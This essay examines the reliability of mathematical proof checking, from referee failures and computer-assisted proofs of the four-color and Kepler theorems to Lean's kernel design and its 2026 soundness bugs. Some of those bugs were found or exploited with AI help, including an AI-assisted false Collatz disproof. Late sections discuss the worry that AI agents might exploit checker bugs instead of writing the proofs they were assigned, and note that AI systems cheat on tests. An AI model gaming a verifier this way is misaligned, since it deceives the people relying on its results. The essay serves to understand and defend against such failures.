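The error stayed hidden partly because the theorem is true, as a computer-assisted proof established in 1976. Nobody could have found a map that needed five colors, and no result that relied on the theorem would have led to a contradiction. Using a theorem tests its statement but provides little evidence about its proof. A different proof, which Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880, didn't expose the error either, and it also stood for eleven years before Julius Petersen found the gap in it. Heawood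 found the error in the first proof by trying its method on a difficult example.

By contrast, the flaw in Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was found within months, because referees questioned him about the proof every day. No one seems to have questioned Kempe in a similar way.

Modern readers can miss errors too, as Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. While lecturing there in 1999 and 2000, he discovered that the proof of a key lemma in one of his papers from the early 1990s was wrong, and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993, and others had used it in their own work. A weaker lemma was enough for the applications, so their results had not revealed the error. Voevodsky concluded that readers hardly ever check a technical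 argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Referees also tend to skip detailed checks in these cases.

An earlier error lasted longer, despite an objection. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in 1991, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson gave an argument that it could not be true. But Simpson could not say which step of their proof was wrong, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in their proof or his argument. Voevodsky believed until 2013 that the original proof was right. By then he had become a leading advocate of proof assistants.

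De Millo and colleagues describe a similar deadlock between an American and a Japanese group who had calculated the same object and got contradictory answers. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced another proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group withdrew to think again. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof does little by itself to raise confidence in a theorem, and that even a proof consisting entirely of calculations can be wrong. The case also shows that people can be certain that one of two proofs is wrong and still fail to find the error by reading.

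### Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

The longest unresolved dispute began in August 2012, when Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers said to prove the abc conjecture. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states the conjecture for positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is only 30. The conjecture is that for any exponent greater than 1, c exceeds d raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

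Mochizuki's argument rests on a large body of new concepts called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, which few people outside his circle could follow. Three months after the release, O'Neil argued that Mochizuki had not yet proved anything, because a proof must convince other mathematicians and convincing them is the author's job. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix said that a specific step, the derivation of a result called Corollary 3.12, failed. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified the theory by treating objects as the same when they must be kept distinct.

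The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. This did little to change minds, and some had said in advance that it would not change theirs. When publication was announced in 2020, Scholze's judgment was unchanged, and the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya saw little change in the community's opinion since 2018 (*Latest on abc*, a blog post from that year). A smaller group accepts the theory and builds on it, as in *The inter-universal Teichmüller theory and new Diophantine results over the rational numbers* (2025).

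Kirti Joshi holds a third position, which has attracted less support. He writes in *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report* (2024) that mathematicians widely accepted the criticism because neither Mochizuki nor his supporters could give satisfactory answers or examples. But in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), he rejects every mathematical assertion in that criticism. Joshi also finds Mochizuki's proof incomplete, and says that his own papers, combined with Mochizuki's, establish the conjecture. Peter Woit writes in *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that both Mochizuki and Scholze disagree with Joshi, and that the experts Woit asked were pessimistic that Joshi has a proof.

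Woit's post also discusses a 2025 report by James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length and came to share the concerns of Scholze and Stix. In the comments, Boyd compares the theory to a program with a syntax error whose two halves run on separate computers, so no error message appears. Mochizuki denounced Boyd's report. *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) treats the objections as misunderstandings and has a section that contrasts "social/political dynamics" with "mathematical truth".

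ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) introduced a group from Japan, the Netherlands and Canada that aims to check the disputed theory by formalizing it in Lean. In April, Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) reported on his own first attempts, including skeletal code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12. He presents formalization as a tool for communication as well as verification.

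When Project LANA gave an interim report on July 17, many of its members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). The papers do not clearly explain why two calculations should be equivalent. The project suspended judgment because its members could not tell whether the proof has a gap or they do not yet understand the theory deeply enough.

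A complete Lean proof would settle whether the abc conjecture is true, but a failed attempt to write one would settle much less. In a comment on Woit's post, the mathematician Timothy Chow points out that no program can show that a person who claims to have a proof is bluffing. Unless someone disproves the conjecture, defenders of the claimed proof can always blame a failed formalization on the people who attempted it.

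Wiles admitted that he could not justify the step his referee had asked about. Mochizuki's critics also named a step, but he does not accept that it fails, and mathematicians have no procedure to force a resolution. They can only stop paying attention to the proof, as most have. This protects them from relying on a doubtful proof, but it would also leave a correct proof unused if its author couldn't explain it.

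### The argument restated for AI

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In November, DeMillo and Lipton responded by applying the 1979 argument to mathematics itself. Producing an argument now costs almost nothing, they write, while human attention is as limited as ever, so a mass release forces mathematicians to work as unpaid moderators. They want AI companies to submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and to send someone who can explain the result and answer questions. A company that presented bad results there would damage its reputation.

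They make three objections to relying on formal proofs. The first is that an AI system may translate a problem wrongly and then give a perfect proof of something else, so mathematicians have to spend days examining definitions. The danger is real, but the definitions are far shorter than the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured an earlier OpenAI release and found that the proofs were 379 times as long as the statements, although reading the statements still takes a specialist.

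The next objection is the regress of trust. DeMillo and Lipton say that anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust the language model that wrote it, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel, in which people found bugs in 2026. But nobody has to trust the model, because the kernel checks the proof whoever wrote it, and independent programs can check it again. DeMillo and Lipton also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several manuscripts as a sign that its automated process is fragile. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, and that the three papers retracted over a sign error had none.

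Their last objection is that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct, because it conveys a single bit and no ideas to use elsewhere. One bit can still be valuable, since other people can then rely on the theorem and know that an explanation is worth looking for. A proof also doesn't have to stay unreadable because an AI system found it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi recount that five mathematicians published a short version the same day, having digested and checked it themselves.

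## Computer-assisted proofs that referees could not check

Decades before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians had to decide what to do with proofs that nobody could read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-color theorem. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson did the same for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal balls. Both proofs used a written argument to reduce the theorem to a long list of cases, which programs then checked.

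These were proofs by computation, not formal proofs. In a proof by computation, a program calculates or searches, and the written argument relies on its output. Readers have to trust that the programmer made no mistake and that the program tested the right thing. In a formal proof, a program checks the reasoning. If the reasoning relies on a calculation, the formal proof must also establish that the calculation is correct and that the theorem follows from it.

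### Reducing every map to a finite list

There are infinitely many maps, so no program can color them all. Appel and Haken's strategy, which goes back to Kempe's failed proof, was to suppose that some maps need five colors and to study one with as few countries as possible. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) explains the two ideas behind this strategy. A set of small clusters of countries is *unavoidable* if every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them. A cluster is *reducible* if any four-coloring of the rest of the map extends to it, possibly after swapping some colors. The smallest five-color map can't contain a reducible cluster, because the rest of the map has fewer countries and so can be four-colored, and that coloring would extend to the whole map. An unavoidable set consisting only of reducible clusters therefore proves the theorem.

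To show that a set is unavoidable, mathematicians suppose that some map contains none of its clusters. They give each country a charge equal to 6 minus its number of borders. If three countries meet at every corner, the charges add up to 12 by Euler's formula. They then move charge between neighbors by fixed rules, which keeps the total at 12. If every country would end up with zero or less, the total could not be 12, so no such map exists.

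Mathematicians show that a cluster is reducible by going through the possible colorings of the ring of countries around it. In 1913 G. D. Birkhoff did this for four five-sided countries inside a ring of six, which has 31 essentially different colorings. Sixteen extend directly to the cluster, and the other fifteen do so after color swaps. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colorings, too many to work through by hand for one cluster after another.

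Appel and Haken's set had 1,476 clusters. Their program tested the clusters for reducibility, which took about 1,200 hours of computing. The argument that the set was unavoidable used 487 rules for moving charge, and readers were supposed to be able to check it by hand.

### What readers could check

Nobody seems to have checked all of the handwritten part either. Robin Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), quotes Appel and Haken's description of it as 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. The most thorough attempt that Thomas knew of was by a master's student named Schmidt, who verified about 40% of the first part in a year.

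Thomas and three colleagues tried to check the proof, soon gave up and wrote their own, which needed only 633 clusters and 32 rules. They also left more of the work to computers, which shortened the part people had to read. Other people then independently verified the new proof, including the computer part. To check that part, readers could write their own programs or inspect the ones Thomas and his colleagues had released.

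The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken had brought experiment into mathematics. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. Nobody could survey the computation, so people believed its result on empirical evidence that the machine was reliable.

Critics replied that by the same reasoning much of traditional mathematics rests on empirical evidence, because anyone who works through a long proof relies on memory and on having read earlier pages correctly. *Proofs versus experiments* (Dalva Secco and Pereira, 2017) instead uses Wittgenstein's sharp distinction between proofs and experiments to clear up confusions about the theorem. An experiment can reveal a surprising fact about the world, but if a computer multiplies two numbers and gets the wrong product, people conclude that the computer failed and don't revise arithmetic.

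Tymoczko was right that trusting a particular run of a program takes evidence about the program and the machine. But trusting a particular reader takes evidence about the reader too, so what matters in practice is how good the evidence is. Running the same code again is weak evidence, as Georges Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* (2008), because it repeats any mistake the programmer made.

### Gonthier's formal proof

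In 2000 Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq to prove that part of the program by Thomas and colleagues was correct. This showed that the code met its specification, but not that the specification was the right one. Only the written argument connected the specification to the coloring of maps, so Gonthier decided to formalize the whole theorem, and finished in 2005.

The formal proof still includes a large computation. Gonthier wrote a program that tests whether a cluster is reducible, and proved in Coq that a cluster is reducible whenever the program outputs "true". Coq then ran the program on each of the 633 clusters. For one of the largest clusters, this replaced about 20 million separate cases with a single step.

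The computation that had worried people was the easiest part to formalize, and took a few months of part-time work. The graph theory took a few years, because the written proofs relied on pictures and on facts that specialists took for granted. Someone who wants to know what Gonthier proved still has to read the definitions in the theorem, but these are only about 140 lines long.

### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

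Johannes Kepler wrote in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. This arrangement fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales and Ferguson reduced the problem to one ball and its close neighbors. They recorded which neighbors were near each other as a graph, a diagram of points and lines. A program listed every graph that a counterexample could produce, more than 5,000 in all, and other programs ruled out each one using inequalities with up to six variables.

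Computers round numbers, so the programs used *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose a program must show that x is greater than arctan x for every x from 1 to 2. Over that range, arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the program can conclude only that the difference is at least 1 − 1.11, which is negative. Splitting the range at 1.5 completes the proof, because the difference is then at least 0.01 on the first half and 0.39 on the second. With six variables, a program may have to split the region a great many times.

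*A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) puts Hales's code at well over 50,000 lines and Ferguson's at 137,000. The second four-color proof had needed fewer than 3,000. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned twelve referees, who began work in 1999. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Rachel Thomas, 2004) reports that they gave up after four years. Their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, was 99% certain that the proof was correct, but the panel could not certify it. "We failed," said Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal. He added that everything the referees had looked at was as Hales described it, but that there was too much to look at.

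The 99% figure was a personal judgment, not based on a measured error rate. Spot checks are also weak evidence for a proof that fails if a single case is wrong. If one of a thousand inequalities is false and the referees test 300 at random, they will miss the false one 70% of the time.

The *Annals* decided to publish the theoretical part and leave the computer part to a specialized journal. The full proof came out in *Discrete and Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it. The *Annals* also changed its policy, which is still on its *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the usual way. They may not check the code line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against errors, for example with interval arithmetic, readable code and repeated calculations. Thomas's report compares this with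 how experiments are treated, which is close to what Tymoczko had said about the four-color theorem.

### Flyspeck

In January 2003, with the review still unresolved, Hales announced a project to prove the conjecture formally. He called it Flyspeck, a word that contains the letters F, P and K in order, for "formal proof of Kepler". Hales (2024) admits in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the project began in frustration, as an attempt to bypass the referees. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, along with independent contributors, finished it in 2014 after about 20 work-years. The proof ran to about half a million lines, most of them in the proof assistant HOL Light.

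Hales's ordinary program could test the revised inequalities in about 10 hours. HOL Light needed about 5,000 hours of processor time, because it had to carry out each arithmetic operation as a logical deduction. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, report that a second run at Radboud University gave identical results. They also used a separate proof assistant, HOL Zero, to replay the main argument, which takes the computational results as given.

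Formalizing the proof corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the written argument, where Hales and Ferguson had not fully justified a simplification. The project also found a bug in the program that listed the graphs. The original calculation never ran the faulty code, so its output was right, but the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the revised proof.

Flyspeck verified a different proof from the one the referees had struggled with. Hales rewrote the mathematics during the project, partly to use a simpler way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. The conjecture is true, but Hales and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original proof or its code. The formal proof also relies on a translation done by hand. The team checked the list of graphs in another proof assistant, Isabelle, then translated the resulting statement into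 HOL Light and assumed it there. Hales calls this translation the project's weakest link. A mistake in it could leave a gap in the proof even if the work in both assistants is correct, although a person can compare the two statements without reading either proof.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Human checking can also fail on a proof that contains no large computation. Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen wanted to replace topological spaces, the usual setting for the study of continuity, with new objects called condensed sets. One difficult theorem would determine whether the new approach could handle analysis with real numbers. They had a proof, but in *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze (2020) asked people to formalize it because "being 99.9% sure is not enough".

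Scholze thought nobody else had dared to look at the details of the proof. Study groups around the world were working through the theory, but all those he knew of had stopped before this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He also had reason to distrust expert approval, because some top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of another conjecture that turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

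Johan Commelin, who led the work in Lean, worried that the project would take years and that other mathematicians would be indifferent, since they already believed Scholze. He therefore asked Scholze to vouch publicly for its importance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021). Scholze's challenge appeared on December 5, 2020. The group finished the technical core in the first half of 2021, and Commelin announced in *blogpost* (2022) that they had completed the main theorem on July 14, 2022.

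In June 2021 Scholze said that the argument had proved correct apart from small imprecisions. One of them had briefly worried him, and he thought an informal check would probably have missed it. He also said that he had not understood why his own proof worked, or why it had to move from the real numbers to a stranger number system. The formalization needed a lot of convex geometry, the study of shapes without dents or holes. This made him see that the proof replaced a non-convex problem about real numbers with a convex one about whole numbers.

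### Who has to do the checking

Proofs by computation have since become far larger. In 2016 a program showed that however one divides the positive whole numbers into two groups, at least one group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Yu and Jia (2025) report in *Truth Without Comprehension* that the program's record of its steps is about 200 terabytes and takes two days to check on a computing cluster. Like DeMillo and Lipton, they worry about having to trust the software and hardware that check it. Independent rechecks such as Flyspeck's replay in HOL Zero reduce that worry, whereas the judgment of the twelve tired referees could not be tested in a comparable way.

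Formal proof also moved most of the work from the checker to the prover. The journal's referees spent four years checking Hales and Ferguson's proof without finishing. Hales and his collaborators put 20 work-years into Flyspeck, and a later referee could rerun the verification. Few authors could have put that much work into one theorem in 2014, so journals kept relying on referees for ordinary papers.

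## How a proof assistant checks a proof, and how the check can fail

In Flyspeck, a program checked the proof that twelve referees could not finish checking, so relying on the result means relying on that program. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

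### From a proof to a verdict

Lean checks a proof the same way no matter how someone produced it. A person can write out every step, copy the proof from an AI system, or call a *tactic*, a small program that builds part of the proof. De Moura compares proving with tactics to a board game in which each tactic is a move that changes the goal, and the proof is finished when no goals are left. Lean assembles the result into a *proof term*, a complete record of the basic steps, and passes it to the kernel, the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects every proof.

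Take the theorem that if "A and B" is true, then "B and A" is true, for any statements A and B. Lean treats a proof of "if P then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A tactic can find such a function automatically, and the proof term amounts to this:

`fun h => And.intro h.right h.left`

Here `h` stands for an arbitrary proof of "A and B". The kernel works out what each part of the term proves:

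1. `h.right` is the second half of `h`, so it proves B.
2. `h.left` is the first half, so it proves A.
3. `And.intro` joins two proofs in the order given, so the result proves "B and A".
4. The whole function therefore proves "if A and B, then B and A".

The kernel compares this last statement with the theorem the author wanted to prove. They match, so it accepts the term. If the author had written `h.left h.right` instead, the term would prove "if A and B, then A and B". The kernel would reject it because it has A where the theorem has B, even though the theorem is true.

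Some comparisons require computation as well as matching symbols. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel computes the left side and finds that it gives the same number as the right. In a real proof the two sides can be enormous expressions, so the kernel uses shortcuts to avoid computing them in full. It also checks definitions, including those of data types such as lists and trees, because a badly formed definition can lead to a contradiction. The kernel bugs of 2026 were in this more complicated code.

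In standard logic, a single contradiction implies every statement, so someone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, can then prove both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

### Two designs for a kernel

In the 1970s, the British computer scientist Robin Milner worked out one way to protect a kernel. Paulson (2026) recalls in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Milner designed the programming language ML specifically to support proof assistants. ML lets a programmer define a protected type, whose values only certain functions can create. In Milner's design, *theorem* is a protected type, and the functions that create theorems are the rules of logic.

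To prove the example this way, the user's program calls one function that assumes "A and B", two that extract B and A, one that joins them into "B and A", and one that turns the assumption into an "if". Each call returns a theorem. Code outside the kernel can call these functions in any order, but it cannot create a theorem any other way, because ML rejects any program that tries. HOL Light, the proof assistant behind most of Flyspeck, works like this, and so does Isabelle. These systems can discard each step once they have carried it out.

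Lean and Rocq keep the proof term instead. The idea goes back to the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who started Automath, one of the first proof assistants, in the late 1960s. A system meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces proofs that a small, separate program can check. Someone who distrusts Lean's kernel can export the proof and run a different checker on it, or write their own.

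The two designs overlap in practice, because a system like Milner's can also write a log of its steps. Flyspeck's replay in HOL Zero depended on such a log.

### What users still have to trust

Every formal proof rests on axioms. Lean proofs normally use three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third concerns grouping equivalent objects together. An author can add more axioms, including false ones, so a careful user asks Lean to list the axioms a proof depends on. Sutherland (2026) did this for Alpöge's proof in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and found only the standard three.

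Lean's axioms are part of a larger logic called type theory, which is less familiar to most mathematicians than set theory. For reassurance, Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the logic would therefore probably be a disaster for ordinary mathematics too. Mistakes in the software are much more likely than such a contradiction.

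Users have to trust the kernel's code and also the tools that turn the code into a running program. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. When the compiler translates the login program, it inserts a secret password. When it translates a new version of itself, it inserts both additions. The attacker can then delete them from the compiler's source code, and every later version will still contain them. Someone could read the source of both the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong.

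A compiler like this could make a flawless kernel accept one particular false theorem. David Wheeler later proposed a test for such attacks. The user compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again, and compares the second result with the original compiler bit by bit. A hidden addition should show up as a difference unless the unrelated compiler contains it too.

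Ordinary mistakes in these tools can have the same effect as an attack, as can hardware faults. Lean uses the GMP library to calculate with very large numbers. Since September it has required a recent version of GMP, because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

The user also needs to know that an intact kernel produced the verdict on the screen. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean displayed with the check marks of a correct one. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a mistake in low-level code for cutting up text, not to a soundness bug in the kernel. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and a program that shares memory with the kernel can interfere with the check.

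Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from people or AI systems that might cheat. It exports the proof, rechecks it separately from the programs in the original file, and confirms that it proves the theorem the user asked for. People still have to judge whether that theorem means what mathematicians intended.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

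The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that it reaches 1 from every starting number, and nobody has found an exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof was invalid, although it contained no `sorry`, the word Lean authors use to mark a missing step. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

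de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Some data types are *nested*, which means that their definitions refer to the type itself inside another type. A tree, for example, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating a simpler auxiliary one. In certain cases a piece of the original played no part in the auxiliary definition, so the kernel dropped it without checking it. A malformed expression in that position was enough to get a proof of `False` accepted.

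Ordinary users would not have run into this mistake, because Lean's front end, which translates what people type, performs the missing check. The mistake mattered only if a program sent a definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker can bypass the front end in other ways, for example by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions from any source.

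Nanoda checked the piece that the official kernel skipped, but it had a separate bug in how it checked another kind of expression. In Kumar's proof, the expression that the kernel skipped was one that the old nanoda would accept. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before the Lean bug was reported, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

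Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation, that models able to find such bugs had recently become available.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the official notice from the same day, warns that the bug could also affect users of comparator and urges anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

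### The bug hunt that followed

This was the second soundness bug in Lean's kernel in a week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records an earlier fix, made on July 22, for a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit that earlier bug, and such programs already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted. The earlier bug could not be used to get a bad proof past Comparator.

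Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more mistakes with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. De Moura's postmortem lists six fixes from this search and says that nanoda caught all of the mistakes behind them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August 10, classes three of these mistakes as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug. Only one of the six could get a false proof past comparator.

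De Moura published a postmortem on the bug hunt on August 24. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated September 14, describes three more ways to prove `False`. Selsam reported all three using OpenAI's internal models.

One of them was in the shortcuts for comparing expressions. The kernel's equality test is incomplete, meaning that it sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. To save time, the kernel stored pairs it had found equal and combined them, so if x matched y and y matched z, it counted x and z as equal. A direct comparison might have failed to recognize x and z as equal, so the kernel's result could depend on which comparisons it had made before. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from this.

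Another bug came from a test that returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression, so the kernel skipped a safeguard. The last was in Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime counts the references to each object, and this count could overflow and corrupt the object. Exploiting the bug required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

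The table shows the five bugs that mattered most for people who check untrusted proofs, and whether nanoda would have stopped them.

| Date of the release with the fix | Where the mistake was | Would nanoda have stopped a false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Check of nested data types | Yes, in its current version, but not the version from a week earlier |
| August 10 | Test of whether a type might be a statement | Yes |
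| September 14 | Stored results of earlier comparisons | Yes |
| September 14 | Test that answered "no" instead of rejecting | No |
| September 14 | Reference counts in the runtime | Yes, because it does not use Lean's runtime |

All three September bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so an honest author would be extremely unlikely to hit one by accident. The danger comes from a prover that searches for such bugs, which AI systems had just shown they could do well.

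Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug because that was easier than finding the proof it had been told to write. In the post, dated December 3, he says he has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. He has seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. He was closely involved all summer, but this is one expert's observation, and an exploit that every checker accepted might never be discovered. The OpenAI agent's exploits show that the ability exists, at least in systems that people have set to work on it.

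### Paulson's objection to stored proofs

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote about the Collatz incident two days after the fix. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he thinks the incident shows what is wrong with storing proof terms. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when your own car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He objects that proof terms take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

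The bug hunt weakened this argument within weeks. As the table shows, a current copy of nanoda would have stopped four of the five bugs. Paulson could correctly reply that people found these bugs by searching for them, and that nanoda did not expose a false theorem that others already believed. But a spare checker is useful if it makes an attack harder, even before anyone attempts one. To get a false theorem past both programs, an attacker has to find either a mistake they share or a mistake in each that can be used together.

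Paulson's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that systems with stored proofs tend to put more into the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for nested data types, and several soundness bugs in Rocq came from rules for recursive functions. Isabelle's developers instead construct these types and functions from a few basic axioms, in code outside the kernel. This is tedious, but a mistake in that code can't produce a contradiction. For users who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has itself been formally verified.

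Breitner's work partly supports Paulson. Breitner thought the worries about nested types in Lean's logic were exaggerated, but agreed that the code for these types involved messy bookkeeping. In August he released a tool that builds all of Lean's data types from five basic ones and supplies proofs that the results behave correctly, which is close to what Paulson wanted. According to the Lean 4.34.0 notes, the tool caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

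### Several kernels, and one with a consistency proof

Lean's developers responded by making it easier to use several checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, introduced in October, that exports a proof and rechecks it with the official kernel in an isolated process. Its "paranoid" mode also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. A public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, had 36 checkers by December.

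More checkers make a shared mistake less likely but can't rule one out. Lean4lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because Carneiro had modeled its handling of data types on the official code. A stronger remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. Carneiro's reason for attempting this, given in *Lean4Lean* (2024), was that Lean, unlike Rust, is designed both for writing programs and for proving things about them, so a kernel written in Lean can be verified in Lean. The verification of Lean4lean was unfinished in summer 2026 and had not reached the part with the bug. De Moura says that completing it would have exposed the mistake.

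Breitner did not want to wait, so on July 30 he asked Anthropic's model Claude for a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical, and he abandoned it. His data-type tool was a by-product of that attempt. His successful project was *con-leche*, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under his close supervision.

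Here, "consistent" means that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, every type and term stands for a set, and all the theorems are true. No model can make `False` true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. This rules out the kind of programming mistake that led to the Collatz incident. The guarantee does not make con-leche slower. It executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, and checks the entire library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

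The guarantee has limits, most of which de Moura spells out. The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

The official kernel, which had just turned out to have bugs, also checked the consistency proof. If it had wrongly accepted the proof, the guarantee would be worthless. But the known bugs took deliberate effort to exploit, and other kernels can check the same proof. Nobody has to trust Claude either, although someone does have to read the consistency theorem and confirm that its statement matches its name.

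The consistency proof covers con-leche's code but not the Lean compiler and runtime that turn it into a running program, so the gap Thompson described remains. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called *con-ron*, and proved with a tool called Aeneas that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime could affect con-leche, but Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to contain the same bug. Like Wheeler's test, this relies on two toolchains not failing in the same way.

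The new checkers were soon in use. When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, volunteers ran it through the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers, as the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

### How far trust has moved from referees to code

Xena describes two extreme reactions to the events of 2026. Some people say that a paper with Lean code must be correct. Others say they learn little from a Lean check, because Lean had a soundness bug and may have more, and because AI systems cheat on tests. Neither view distinguishes a prover that makes mistakes from one that attacks the checker.

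A kernel is far better than a referee at catching honest mistakes, because it checks every step and its result doesn't depend on the author's reputation. In the formula for accepted claims, f is close to zero for false proofs caused by ordinary errors.

An average failure rate is the wrong measure when the prover looks for bugs in the checker. A referee who misses a false lemma lets through one bad paper, but someone who knows of a soundness bug in every checker a community uses can get any false theorem accepted. It is therefore much more valuable to find these bugs before an attacker does, and AI systems can help with that too, as OpenAI's did.

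Another advantage of code is that after someone fixes a mistake in the kernel, anyone can rerun the check on every stored proof and see which ones fail. A journal that discovers a referee was careless can't rerun that person's checks, so it would have to find new readers for every paper the referee approved.

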